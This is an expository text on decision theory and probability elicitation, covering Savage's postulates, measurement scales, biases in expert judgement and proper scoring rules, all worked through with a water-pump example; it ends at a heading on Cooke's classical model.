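# Turning Judgement and Sparse Data into Numbers for Decisions, and When a Ranking Is Enough

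## What a decision model needs and what "ordinal" means

Decision theory is the study of how to choose among options when the result depends on something the chooser does not know. Its standard advice is to score how good each possible result is, give each unknown a probability, and take the option with the best average score. Decision analysis applies this advice in medicine, business, engineering and public policy, where the numbers often have to come from people's opinions and a few records. Much of the field is about how to get numbers from these sources, and some of it is about how to decide without them, using only judgements like "this is likelier than that" and "this result is better than that one".

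The usual way to set out a decision follows *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) by the statistician Leonard Savage. A state is a way the world may be, an act is an option open to the decision maker, and an outcome is what an act leads to in a given state. In Savage's example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Each of these three acts has one outcome if the egg is good and another if it is rotten, so there are six outcomes.

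### The pump

A water company has an ageing pump that may be sound, worn or failing, and nobody can tell which without taking it apart. The company can wait, repair the pump now or replace it. The table gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is, from 0 for a breakdown to 100 for a sound pump left alone. The bottom row shows one expert's subjective probabilities, numbers from 0 to 1 for how strongly she believes the pump is in each state.

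| Act | Sound | Worn | Failing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 60 | 0 | 66 |
| Repair | 80 | 80 | 30 | 70 |
| Replace | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| *Expert's probability* | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | |

The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities over the states, weighted by the states' probabilities. For Wait, that is 100 × 0.45 + 60 × 0.35 + 0 × 0.20 = 66. For Repair, it is 36 + 28 + 6 = 70, and for Replace, it is 60 whatever the probabilities are. Based on this expert's opinion, the company should repair.

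A different expert might disagree, so it helps to know which opinions favour which act. Call the probabilities of sound, worn and failing p1, p2 and p3. Compared with Repair, Wait gains 20 if the pump is sound, loses 20 if it is worn and loses 30 if it is failing. Wait is therefore the better of the two exactly when 20·p1 − 20·p2 − 30·p3 is above zero. The three probabilities add up to 1, so p1 equals 1 − p2 − p3, and putting that in gives 20 − 40·p2 − 50·p3 > 0. Dividing by ten leaves a short test: Wait beats Repair exactly when 4·p2 + 5·p3 is below 2. The expert's figures give 1.4 + 1.0 = 2.4. Had she moved 0.10 of her belief from worn to sound, the sum would have been exactly 2 and the two acts would have tied. (Repair beats Replace, by the same kind of sum, whenever p3 is below 0.4.)

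The table already simplifies a good deal. Hansson (1994), in *Decision Theory*, points out that real lists of options are often open, because people think of new ones as they go, while the theory nearly always treats the list as closed. For example, the company could also hire a standby pump, but the theory can assess that option only once someone has thought of it.

### Ordinal and interval scales

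The meaning of a utility of 80 depends on the type of scale it belongs to. As Hand (1996) explains in *Statistics and Theory of Measurement*, the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales in the 1940s by which changes to the numbers leave an equally legitimate set of numbers. For example, length can be measured equally well in inches or centimetres, so a sensible conclusion about length should hold in either unit.

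On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers carries information, so 1, 2, 3 could be relabelled 1, 2, 50 without changing what they mean. Sorting such numbers and picking out the largest, smallest or middle one is valid, but their sums and averages have no fixed meaning because they change with the labels. On an interval scale, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, the sizes of the gaps also carry information, and only the zero and the unit are arbitrary. Averages and comparisons of differences are therefore meaningful, but ratios of the values are not. For example, 90 °F is not three times as hot as 30 °F. Probabilities have a fixed zero and a fixed maximum, so their ratios are meaningful too.

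In the pump example, multiplying every utility by 3 and subtracting 50, which an interval scale permits, changes the expected utilities to 148, 160 and 130, and Repair is still the best act. Lowering Repair's two 80s to 65 in the original table keeps the outcomes in the same order, because 65 is still between 60 and 100, but Repair's expected utility drops to 58 and it goes from first place to last. Someone who knew only the order of the outcomes could have written either table. A ranking of probabilities also leaves the choice open. "Sound is likelier than worn, and worn is likelier than failing" fits the expert's figures, but it also fits probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, for which the test sum is 1.3 and Wait is the better act.

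Statisticians have disagreed about Stevens's types for decades. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to software designers using them as a guide to data analysis. That dispute has little bearing on the case here, where changing the labels changes which act the company should choose.

### How Savage gets numbers out of preferences

Expected utility thus needs exact probabilities and utilities on an interval scale, which seems demanding. Before Savage, theorists derived one by assuming the other. As *On rereading Savage* (2021) recounts, some used betting arguments to derive probabilities, assuming the value of money, while John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived utilities, assuming probabilities. Savage derived both from a person's preferences among acts, provided the preferences satisfy certain postulates.

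Savage first requires that a person can compare any two acts and that the comparisons never run in a circle. His second requirement, the sure-thing principle, is that the choice between two acts doesn't depend on the states in which they lead to the same outcome. In his example, a businessman would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrats would, so he buys it without knowing who will win. Under a third postulate, an outcome that is better than another is better whichever state it occurs in.

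Savage defines likelihood through bets. He imagines a man holding a brown egg and a white one, and offers him a dollar if the egg he picks is good. If the man picks the brown egg, then the brown egg is, for him, more likely to be good. Under the fourth postulate, his pick does not depend on the size of the prize, and under the fifth, at least one prize is worth having. The first five postulates are enough to order events by likelihood. The ordering covers every pair of events and ranks none below the impossible event. Adding the same event to both sides of a comparison never reverses it, as long as that event does not overlap with either side.

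The sixth postulate turns this ordering into numbers. Suppose a person ranks event B below event C. Savage requires that the set of all states can be divided so finely that adding any one piece to B still leaves it below C. He argues that a coin can be tossed often enough to make each particular sequence of heads and tails so improbable that adding it to B doesn't change the ranking. These pieces can then be used to measure probability. Ten tosses of a coin that the pump expert thinks fair have 1,024 equally likely sequences. If she would rather stake a prize on "the pump is failing" than on any 204 of them, but would rather stake it on any 205 of them than on the pump failing, her probability that it is failing lies between 204/1,024 and 205/1,024, or about 0.2. More tosses narrow the gap, and in the limit only one probability fits.

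Once the probabilities are known, the last step is to find the utilities, which the person can do by comparing each outcome with a gamble between the best outcome and the worst. The 80 for repairing a sound pump means that she finds it exactly as good as an 80 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 20 per cent chance of the worst. The values of 0 for the worst outcome and 100 for the best are arbitrary, but once they are chosen, her preferences fix all the other utilities. The utilities therefore form an interval scale, which is what the averaging requires. A seventh postulate only extends the result to acts with infinitely many possible outcomes, as Gaifman and Liu (2017) explain in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*.

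So comparisons alone can determine a unique set of probabilities, and utilities that are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit. But the sixth postulate, the last one that the probabilities need, cannot hold with finitely many states. If failing is the least likely state that the person does not rule out, the impossible event ranks below it, so the postulate requires a way to divide the states into pieces that are each less likely than failing. But some piece has to contain sound, worn or failing, and each of those is at least as likely as failing. The pump table therefore violates the postulate. To satisfy it, one has to keep splitting each state without end by imaginary coin tosses ("worn, and the coin falls heads, tails, tails…").

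Davidson and Suppes (1956), in *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility*, objected that infinite sets had no firm foundation here until somebody had shown that people's choices allow such measurement at all. Suppes's theory in *The Role of Subjective Probability and Utility in Decision Making* works with any number of states, but it requires letting the person toss a coin between two acts.

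### Finite orderings, with and without a probability

Bruno de Finetti, the Italian pioneer of subjective probability, hoped to do without the coins. In 1949 he conjectured that a complete ordering of finitely many events always fits some probability if it is transitive, places every uncertain event between the impossible and the certain, and respects the rule about adding the same separate event to both sides. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg refuted him ten years later. Snow (2005), in *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement*, sets out their counterexample, an ordering of the 32 events that one can form from five states, a to e. It obeys all of de Finetti's rules and includes these four comparisons:

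| More likely | Less likely |
|---|---|
| a or c or d | b or e |
| a or e | c or d |
| b or c | a or d |
| d | a or c |

The probabilities in each column add up to 2a + b + 2c + 2d + e, yet the left column would have to be larger, since it is larger in every row. No probabilities can do that. Snow also restates the puzzle as bets, each paying a dollar if its event happens. Someone with this ordering prefers the left-hand bet in every row, and so expects more from the four on the left than from the four on the right, although the two sets pay the same whichever state turns out to be true. In 1964 Dana Scott published a more general theorem, which states that an ordering fits some probability unless it contains a list of comparisons like this one, at least one of them strict, in which every state appears equally often on both sides.

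A ranking can pass all of de Finetti's checks and still fit no set of probabilities, but only when there are at least five states. The pump has three, so the problem can't arise there. Once the expert has ranked sound as likelier than worn, and worn as likelier than failing, the only comparison left is whether the pump is likelier to be sound than to be either worn or failing, and each answer fits some set of probabilities. If the company's engineers distinguished five conditions instead, an expert's ranking of every combination of them could have this problem.

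Fitting some probability is also less than fitting only one. Elliott, in *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, gives conditions under which two finite orderings, one of acts by preference and one of events by confidence, together determine a unique probability:

- The preferences are complete and transitive, and a better outcome in a state that matters makes for a better act.
- The person prefers a prize staked on E to the same prize staked on F exactly when she is more confident of E.
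- Some event is exactly as likely as its opposite.
- The outcomes stand at equal steps of value, and only differences in steps affect a choice.
- There are enough outcomes to set a rate of exchange between any two states, and the rates agree with one another.

We can infer a person's probabilities from the exchange rates she accepts. If she is indifferent between gaining one step of value if E happens and three steps if it doesn't, she is treating E as three times as likely as its opposite. The idea goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, who used an even-chance event to measure utilities, then used the utilities to measure belief. Savage derives probabilities first, then utilities.

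Elliott shows what the second ordering adds with three sets of probabilities for three states: 1/2, 1/3, 1/6; 1/2, 3/8, 1/8; and 1/2, 2/5, 1/10. All three sets put every event in the same order of likelihood, so comparing how likely the events are can't tell the sets apart, but preferences can. The difference wouldn't change the water company's decision, because all three sets give Repair, with test sums of about 2.17, 2.13 and 2.10.

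The conditions are so strict that every probability must be a whole multiple of the smallest one above zero. The pump expert's probabilities do not meet this requirement, since 0.45 is not a multiple of 0.20, and her case also fails the conditions on the even-chance event and the equal steps. Elliott says the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and offers them as a proof that such cases exist. They do not describe people's usual preferences.

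### The complaint behind qualitative decision theory

Some of the first computer programs for medical diagnosis, in the 1960s, used probabilities and expected utility. Many researchers in artificial intelligence then lost interest in this approach. *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (Henrion, Breese and Horvitz, 1991) attributes this partly to a belief that decision theory was hopelessly intractable and could not express the rich structure of what people know. During the 1990s, a more specific complaint led to a new field, qualitative decision theory. Its researchers wanted programs that could plan and give advice, and they observed that people seldom have the numbers the theory requires. For example, a maintenance engineer may say that a pump is probably just worn and that a breakdown in winter would be far worse than a wasted repair, without having a number for either judgement.

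Henrion and colleagues give a practical reply. They argue that subjective probability is very well suited to scarce data, and that decision analysis replaces one hard judgement about what to do with several easier ones about the parts. Savage's theorem provides a deeper reply. Its axioms require a person only to have preferences between pairs of acts, not to state any numbers, and the numbers summarise those preferences.

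That is a good answer to the charge that the numbers are meaningless, but a weaker one to the charge that people do not have them, because the theorem needs so many comparisons. The pump table has five levels of outcome and three states, which makes 125 conceivable acts and 7,750 pairs to compare, though only three of those acts are available. Some of the others are unrealistic. Savage's proof uses acts that bring the same outcome in every state, including one that delivers all the benefits of a sound, untouched pump when the pump is failing. Gaifman and Liu find this hard to accept, and prove that two such acts are enough if each act has finitely many outcomes. Completeness is also demanding. Hansson says he cannot tell whether he prefers the Goldberg Variations to Beethoven's Ninth or likes them equally. Savage considered allowing for acts that a person cannot compare, but guessed that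 this would be unproductive. However, he valued his postulates chiefly as a way to check his own decisions for consistency, and a person can use them that way without having all the preferences in advance.

Qualitative methods look for rules that need only the few comparisons people already hold, such as a ranking of three states and a ranking of the outcomes. The likely dominance rule, for instance, ranks one act above another if it is more likely to turn out better. Numerical methods need more comparisons, so analysts have to ask people for them, and the answers depend a good deal on how they ask.

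## Asking one person for a probability

Elicitation is a structured procedure for getting a person's beliefs or preferences into a usable form. The person whose judgement is used is called the assessor, and an analyst usually asks the questions. Psychologists have found that plain requests for a number produce biased answers, even from experts, as Renooij (2001) explains in *Probability Elicitation for Belief Networks*. Analysts therefore take several steps before and after asking the question, rather than just asking the pump expert how likely it is that the pump is failing and writing down 0.20.

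### From question to answer

The first step is to define the event. "Failing" is too vague, because two engineers could take the same pump apart and still disagree about whether the expert was right. "If we dismantle the pump on Monday, the bearing clearance will exceed the maker's limit" is better. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues advise stating the time, place, units and method of investigation. Nobody has to carry out the check, but it should be possible in principle.

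It can also help to ask about something easier than the quantity the decision needs. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan (2019) describes a project for the UK Department of Health that needed the number of long-term illnesses among people aged 85 and over in 2035. He asked only for the percentage change in the rate per thousand people, because good data already existed on the current rate and the future population.

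The second step is to review the evidence. People tend to judge an event likely if examples come to mind easily, so an expert who dealt with a burst pump last month may give that failure too much weight. O'Hagan recommends giving the expert a dossier of all the relevant evidence to read before answering. Hemming and colleagues prefer to withhold background information until after the first round of answers, because people can anchor on the figures in it, even irrelevant ones. For the pump, a reasonable compromise would be to show the expert the raw inspection records but nobody else's estimate.

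Then the analyst asks the questions, preferably after the expert has practised on events whose frequencies are known. Renooij recommends keeping sessions to an hour or less and writing down anything the expert mentions that doesn't fit the answer format.

The analyst next checks that the answers are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. For example, the probabilities of sound, worn and failing have to add up to 1. Renooij also suggests asking about an event and its opposite separately. If the expert gives 0.20 to "failing" and 0.70 to "not failing", the analyst can show her both answers and ask which one she would change. The analyst can also adjust the answers with a formula. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, cite an experiment in which adjusting four related judgements to make them coherent improved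 accuracy by a Cohen's d of 0.96, which is large. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

Finally, the analyst points out consequences of the answers that the assessor may not have noticed. The pump expert's figures imply that the pump is more likely than not to be either worn or failing (0.55). If that surprises her, she should revise them. When an expert assesses the same event under several conditions, such as a pump with and without heavy vibration, Renooij recommends showing the answers side by side and asking whether the differences look right.

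### Scales, frequencies, wheels and bets

The quickest way to ask is with a marked scale. The assessor puts a cross on a line running from 0 to 100 per cent, and the analyst measures its position. Experts often prefer this to writing a number, which suggests more accuracy than they feel they have. Some scales also include words such as "probable", which a later section covers. People tend to mark too close to the middle of the line, and if they mark several answers on one line, they tend to space them evenly. Renooij suggests using a fresh line for each question to avoid the spacing problem. Very small probabilities are also hard to distinguish, because 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 are less than a millimetre apart on a 10-centimetre line.

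Another way is to ask about imagined frequencies: "Think of 100 pumps of this make and age, with this service record. How many of them are failing?" This format makes it easier to see when one group is part of another. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When researchers asked how many of 100 people like Linda fit each description, most correctly gave the smaller number to the feminist bank tellers.

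The format stops working if the assessor can't picture the 100 cases. Renooij describes two experts at the Netherlands Cancer Institute who assessed probabilities for cancer of the oesophagus, which is rare in the Netherlands. They often could not imagine 100 patients with the same kind of tumour.

A probability wheel lets an assessor give a probability without stating a number. It is a disc with a red section, a green section and a spinning pointer. The analyst asks her which is more likely, that the pump is failing or that the pointer will stop on red, and changes the size of the red section until she can't choose. The red share of the disc is then her probability that the pump is failing. Savage made the same comparison with coin tosses, and the wheel puts it in a form that takes a few minutes. It is still slow if there are hundreds of probabilities to find, and very thin red sections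 are hard to tell apart. The assessor may also realise that she is just estimating how much of the disc is red, and the biases of direct estimates can then return.

The analyst can turn the wheel into a reference lottery by offering the same prize for "failing" and for "red". The expert will choose whichever she thinks gives the better chance of the prize, whether she dislikes risk or enjoys it, so her attitude to risk doesn't affect the answer. Her attitude does matter if the alternative is a sure sum of money. Suppose she can have either 10,000 if the pump is failing and nothing otherwise, or a fixed amount for certain. The usual calculation divides the fixed amount at which she is indifferent by 10,000, so 2,000 would give a probability of 0.20. But if she is risk averse, and her satisfaction equals the square root of the money, a 0.20 chance of 10,000 gives her 0.20 × 100 = 20 units of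 satisfaction, the same as a certain 400. The analyst would then put her probability at 0.04, although she believes it is 0.20.

Symmetric bets also limit this distortion, and they need no wheel. The analyst offers the assessor both sides of one bet:

- win 8 if the pump is worn, and lose 5 if it isn't; or
- lose 8 if the pump is worn, and win 5 if it isn't.

The analyst changes the stakes until the pump expert has no preference between the two sides of the bet. Suppose this happens when the stakes are 8 if the pump is worn and 5 if it is not. If p is her probability that the pump is worn, then 8p − 5(1 − p) = −8p + 5(1 − p). This gives 16p = 10(1 − p), so p = 5/13, or about 0.38. She gave 0.35 when asked directly, so the analyst should show her both figures.

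Suppose that every loss hurts her twice as much as an equal gain pleases her. The equation becomes 8p − 10(1 − p) = −16p + 5(1 − p), and the answer is still 5/13, because both sides of the bet contain a gain and a loss. Offering her only a choice between the first side and not betting would work less well. If she were barely willing to accept the first side, her real probability would be 10/18, or 0.56, but an analyst who ignored her dislike of losses would still calculate 0.38. With other kinds of risk aversion, the effects cancel only approximately, so small stakes are best.

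These bets can all give the wrong probability when the assessor already has a stake in the event. Suppose the expert will lose her bonus if the pump is failing, which would make extra money worth twice as much to her. She believes the probability of this is 0.20, so a prize for "failing" is worth 2 × 0.20 = 0.40 to her. The wheel pays whether or not the pump is failing, so the same prize on a red section covering a fraction q of the wheel is worth q × (2 × 0.20 + 1 × 0.80), or 1.2q. She is indifferent when q is one third, so the analyst records 0.33 instead of 0.20. The recorded probability is much closer to 0.4, the point at which replacing the pump becomes better than repairing it.

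A simple remedy is to leave out the prizes and ask which event is likelier, although someone with a bonus at risk may still slant her answer. Prizes can also be distasteful, as in Renooij's example of a doctor who wins a two-week holiday if a patient dies.

### Fitting a distribution to a few answers

For an unknown quantity, such as the share of the company's older pumps that are failing, the analyst needs a whole probability distribution. Nobody can state one directly, so the analyst asks for a few points on the distribution and fits a curve to them.

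O'Hagan's preferred sequence starts with the lowest and highest plausible values. The assessor then imagines someone reporting a true value just outside her range. If she wouldn't conclude that the report must be mistaken, she should widen the range. Suppose the pump expert settles on 0.02 and 0.60. She next gives her median as 0.20, meaning that she thinks the true share is equally likely to be above or below it. She then supposes that the share is above 0.20 and splits that upper part into two equally likely ranges at 0.30, which is her upper quartile.

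The beta distribution is a common choice for shares because it covers exactly the values from 0 to 1. Its height at x is proportional to x^(a−1) × (1 − x)^(b−1), and a computer can search for the a and b that best fit the expert's answers. Here a = 2 and b = 7 fit well. The probability that the share is below x is then 1 − (1 − x)^8 − 8x(1 − x)^7, which is 0.497 at 0.20 and 0.745 at 0.30, close to the expert's 0.50 and 0.75. The curve also puts only about 1 per cent of the probability beyond each of her plausible limits.

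The mean of this distribution is a/(a + b) = 2/9, or 0.22. It is higher than the median because the curve has a longer tail on the right. If the company picks one of these pumps at random, 0.22 is also the expert's probability that it is failing, so that is the figure for the decision table. (How much such a prior should count against data is a matter for a later section.)

The analyst can still use the lower quartile to check the fitted curve. The curve puts it at about 0.12, so the analyst asks whether the share is as likely to be below 0.12 as between 0.12 and 0.20. If the expert says 0.16 would be a better dividing point, no beta distribution matches all three answers. The expert can revise one of her answers, or the analyst can try another type of curve.

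Even if she accepts 0.12, other curves may fit about as well. In *elicito*, a software package for this kind of fitting, Bockting and Bürkner (2025) warn that an expert's answers usually leave several distributions equally possible. They suggest repeating the fit from different starting points and asking the expert which results are plausible. In the pump example, a lognormal curve can match the median and upper quartile exactly, with a lower quartile of 0.13, which hardly anyone could distinguish from 0.12. But it gives a 6.4 per cent probability that more than half the pumps are failing, against 3.5 per cent for the beta curve. If the decision depends on that possibility, the analyst should ask the expert about it directly.

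Some misfits don't matter. In the health project, the chosen curve gave zero probability to a fall of more than 2 per cent in the illness rate. O'Hagan pointed this out to the experts, who decided they could ignore a fall that large.

### Anchoring

People's estimates tend to shift towards a number they already have in mind. O'Hagan tested this on two groups of about 90 people taking his courses. One group gave the probability that the 2011 census of England and Wales recorded more than 8 million Muslims, then the probability that it recorded more than 2 million. The other group answered in the opposite order. Those who started with 8 million gave higher probabilities on average to both questions, and this held in all ten courses, except for one question in one course. The participants were not a random sample of any population, but O'Hagan assigned the order at random within each course.

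This is the reason for O'Hagan's sequence, in which every number comes from the assessor. She names a low value and a high one before choosing her median, and he expects their effects on it roughly to cancel out. *More-Or-Less Elicitation* goes further and replaces direct estimates with a series of choices. A computer presents the choices and works out the range of values consistent with the assessor's answers. In four experiments, this method produced much less overconfident ranges and more accurate best guesses than eight methods of direct estimation.

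### Dividing up the possibilities

Answers also depend on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied this with a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start. The full diagram had six named causes and a seventh branch for all other problems. Some students saw it complete, while others saw versions with three of the named causes removed. All of them estimated how many out of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch they could see. Anyone who saw a shortened diagram should have moved the missing causes into "all other problems". The results are from Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*:

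| Cause | Full diagram (93 people) | Starting system, ignition and mischief removed (29) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 0.264 | 0.432 | – |
| Starting system | 0.195 | – | 0.357 |
| Fuel system | 0.193 | 0.309 | – |
| Ignition | 0.144 | – | 0.343 |
| Engine | 0.076 | 0.116 | – |
| Mischief | 0.051 | – | 0.073 |
| All other problems | 0.078 | 0.140 | 0.227 |
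| *"All other problems" if nothing were forgotten* | 0.078 | 0.468 | 0.611 |

Participants gave most of the probability of the missing causes to the causes still listed. The researchers then repeated the study with car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Mechanics with a shortened diagram gave 0.215 to "all other problems", whereas the answers of those with the full diagram implied 0.441. Slovic and colleagues conclude that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing causes as ordinary people, but their figures suggest the mechanics did a little better than that. The mechanics moved about two fifths of the missing probability into "other", compared with about one sixth for students with the same diagram, though there were only 29 mechanics in all.

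Splitting a category has the opposite effect to removing one. In the 1978 study, a cause seemed more important when it appeared as two branches. O'Hagan found a similar effect when he asked people on one course how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. Those who saw a single category for "less than 60" gave it an average probability of 0.077. Those who saw it split into "50 to 59" and "less than 50" gave the two a combined average of 0.104. The group was small, and O'Hagan treats the result as supportive rather than conclusive. He links it to a tendency to spread probability evenly over the categories shown, so he prefers to ask for medians and quartiles rather than have people divide counters among bins.

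In the pump example, an analyst might split "sound" into "as new" and "lightly used". If that moved 0.10 of the expert's probability from "worn" to "sound", Wait would tie with Repair, even without any new information about the pump.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people neglect "all other problems". The missing causes may not come to mind, people may be unsure which causes belong under which label, or they may trust the diagram to be complete. To guard against these, the analyst can, respectively, ask the assessor to list further causes before giving any numbers, define each category, and warn her that the list she was given is incomplete.

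### Ranges that are too narrow

Moore and Healy define overprecision as excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate in *Trouble With Overconfidence*. Researchers usually test for it by asking people for a range that has a 90 per cent chance of containing some number, such as the length of the Nile. Moore and Healy report that these ranges contain the right answer less than half the time. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give ranges meant to be 98 per cent certain, 20 to 50 per cent of the true values fall outside them, when only 2 per cent should.

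They also describe a test of seven internationally known geotechnical engineers, who predicted how high an embankment could be built before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have an even chance of containing the true height, and all seven ranges missed it. If the ranges really had even chances and the engineers' errors were independent, the probability of seven misses would have been 1 in 128. But all seven were judging the same embankment, probably with similar methods, so the result is weaker evidence against their judgement than it looks.

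People are also too sure of single answers. In one experiment, 66 people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. They were right 73 per cent of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, and 90 per cent of the time when they gave odds of a million to one. Another group first had a 20-minute lecture on probability and odds, but still gave odds of at least 50 to 1 on about a third of the questions. Odds that high imply that at least 98 per cent of the answers should be correct, but only 83 per cent were. Willingness to bet can show that people believe their odds, but it doesn't make the odds accurate. Most participants in these studies were eager to bet on theirs, and they lost heavily (the researchers gave the money back).

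One objection is that researchers may choose questions because the answers are surprising. O'Hagan notes that a careful person could then miss more often than her stated confidence allows. Experiments by Mandel and colleagues suggest that this explains at most part of the overconfidence. They asked some general-knowledge questions and others about the survey's own participants, such as what percentage had petted a cat in the last three days. The ranges did worst on general knowledge, which fits the objection, but they contained the truth too rarely on both kinds of question. Overall, ranges adjusted to 80 per cent confidence contained the truth only 62 to 67 per cent of the time.

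Part of the trouble may be that people don't distinguish between high levels of confidence. O'Hagan asked course participants to imagine driving a passenger to Heathrow, a trip that normally takes 33 minutes. Some first gave a time they were 95 per cent sure of beating, while others first gave a time they were "almost sure" of beating. Both groups' answers averaged about 90 minutes.

Patrik Hansson, Juslin and Winman, in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, offer another explanation, which is that people recall a few cases and treat them as if they showed the full range. Suppose an engineer remembers four similar pumps and gives their shortest and longest lifetimes as her limits. The next pump from the same population has only a three in five chance of falling within those limits. Judging how likely a given range is to contain the true value is easier,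 because the share of remembered cases inside a fixed range is not systematically too high or too low.

This suggests letting the assessor choose the range first and then state her confidence in it. In the four-step method, she gives the lowest realistic value, the highest, a best guess and the chance that the truth lies between the limits. In the older three-point method, the analyst fixes the confidence level in advance. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested the four steps in three studies with 79 epidemiologists, ecologists and other specialists. The experts' 80 per cent ranges contained the truth 68.1 per cent of the time on average, a smaller shortfall than in earlier research. In the two studies that compared the methods, the four steps reduced overconfidence by a Cohen's d of 0.61, though this estimate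 is imprecise (95 per cent interval 0.04 to 1.18).

Analysts compare such ranges by converting them to a common level of confidence. The pump expert might give limits of 0.10 and 0.40, a best guess of 0.20 and 60 per cent confidence. To convert this range to 80 per cent confidence, the formula Mandel and colleagues use multiplies each limit's distance from the best guess by 80/60, which gives new limits of 0.07 and 0.47. This is only a rule of thumb, since a bell-shaped distribution would need a factor of about 1.5 instead of 1.33. For the probability of a single event, Hemming and colleagues drop the fourth question, because people find it hard to say how confident they are in a degree of belief.

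The four-step method also asks for the limits before the best guess, which is meant to make the assessor consider extreme cases and keep her from anchoring on her guess. Mandel and colleagues tested the order on its own in three online experiments with 550 people. Everyone answered the same four questions, but half gave the best guess first and half gave it last. The order had no significant effect on the width of the ranges, on people's confidence or on how often the ranges contained the truth. Best guesses were slightly better when they came last, with an average error of about 20 percentage points instead of 22 (d = 0.285). If the four steps do improve ranges, the benefit therefore probably comes from letting people state their own confidence. Asking for limits first takes no extra work if the analyst needs them anyway, but it isn't worth adding three questions just to improve a best guess.

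Dividing the possible answers into intervals and asking for the probability of each may not reduce overconfidence, although an earlier study suggested that it did. In *A Simple Remedy for Overprecision in Judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) found that ranges calculated from these probabilities were wider, and more often right, than ranges people gave directly. But people may put a little probability in every interval just because it is listed. Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, avoided this problem by asking everyone for a best guess, having only some of them assign probabilities to intervals, and then measuring everyone's confidence in the same way. They expected to confirm the earlier result, but in ten studies, mostly about football scores and other people's preferences, assigning the probabilities sometimes had no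 effect and usually made people more confident. Hu and Simmons think that it reinforces what people already believe. An analyst may still need a full distribution for the decision model, but should not count on asking for one to make the assessor more cautious.

Widening every range by a fixed amount may not be a reliable substitute for these steps. The psychologist Jonathan Baron, quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), doubts that any mathematical correction will work consistently, though he thinks some psychological methods might help a lot. The right correction also depends on the range's confidence level. Mandel and colleagues cite a study in which 90 per cent ranges were too narrow, 70 per cent ranges were about right and 50 per cent ranges were too wide. The company would need a record of the pump expert's earlier answers and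 the actual outcomes to know how far to adjust her ranges.

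## Scoring assessors and combining their answers

To learn from an assessor's record, an analyst needs a scoring rule, which turns a stated probability and the actual outcome into a number. When several experts disagree, the analyst can also use their scores to give more weight to those who have done well. Researchers still dispute how much this weighting improves the combined answer.

### Scores that reward honesty

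The best-known rule is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the pump expert gives "failing" a probability of 0.20, her score is 0.04 if the pump turns out not to be failing and 0.64 if it is.

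This score gives her a reason to report the probability she believes. If she believes p and reports r, her expected loss is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which simplifies to (r − p)² + p(1 − p). Her report doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when r equals p. If she believes 0.7, reporting 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.21. Reporting 0.9 adds 0.2², or 0.04, for a total of 0.25.

Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, call a rule strictly proper if assessors get their best expected score only by stating their true beliefs. A linear score, which uses the absolute difference between the report and the outcome instead of its square, fails this test. An assessor who believes an event has probability 0.7 and reports r has an expected loss of 0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r, or 0.7 − 0.4r. This falls as r rises, so the best report is 1, with an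 expected loss of 0.30 compared with 0.42 for reporting 0.7.

The same thing happens with three states. If the company paid the pump expert in proportion to the probability she gave to the pump's actual state, she would expect to earn the most by giving a probability of 1 to "sound", the state she thinks most likely. The test sum would then be 0 instead of 2.4, and the company would wait instead of repairing.

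The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so an assessor who gives zero probability to an event that then happens has an infinite loss, whereas the worst possible Brier score is 1.

An assessor can be honest and well calibrated and still tell the company very little. Suppose two of ten pumps are failing. Ann gives every pump a 0.2 probability of failing. Ben gives 0.5 to four pumps, including the two that are failing, and 0 to the other six. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Ben's average Brier score is better (0.10 against Ann's 0.16) because he has narrowed down which pumps are failing.

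The Brier score also shows why averaging opinions often works. If one forecaster says 0.2, another says 0.6 and the event happens, their losses are 0.64 and 0.16, or 0.40 on average. The averaged forecast of 0.4 would have a loss of only 0.36. If the event doesn't happen, their average loss is 0.20, and the averaged forecast's loss is 0.16. In both cases the averaged forecast's loss is lower by 0.04, which is the variance of the two forecasts (their average squared distance from their mean). The same rule holds for any number of forecasters, so the averaged forecast can never do worse than the individual forecasts do on average, although the best of them may still beat it.

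### Cooke's classical model

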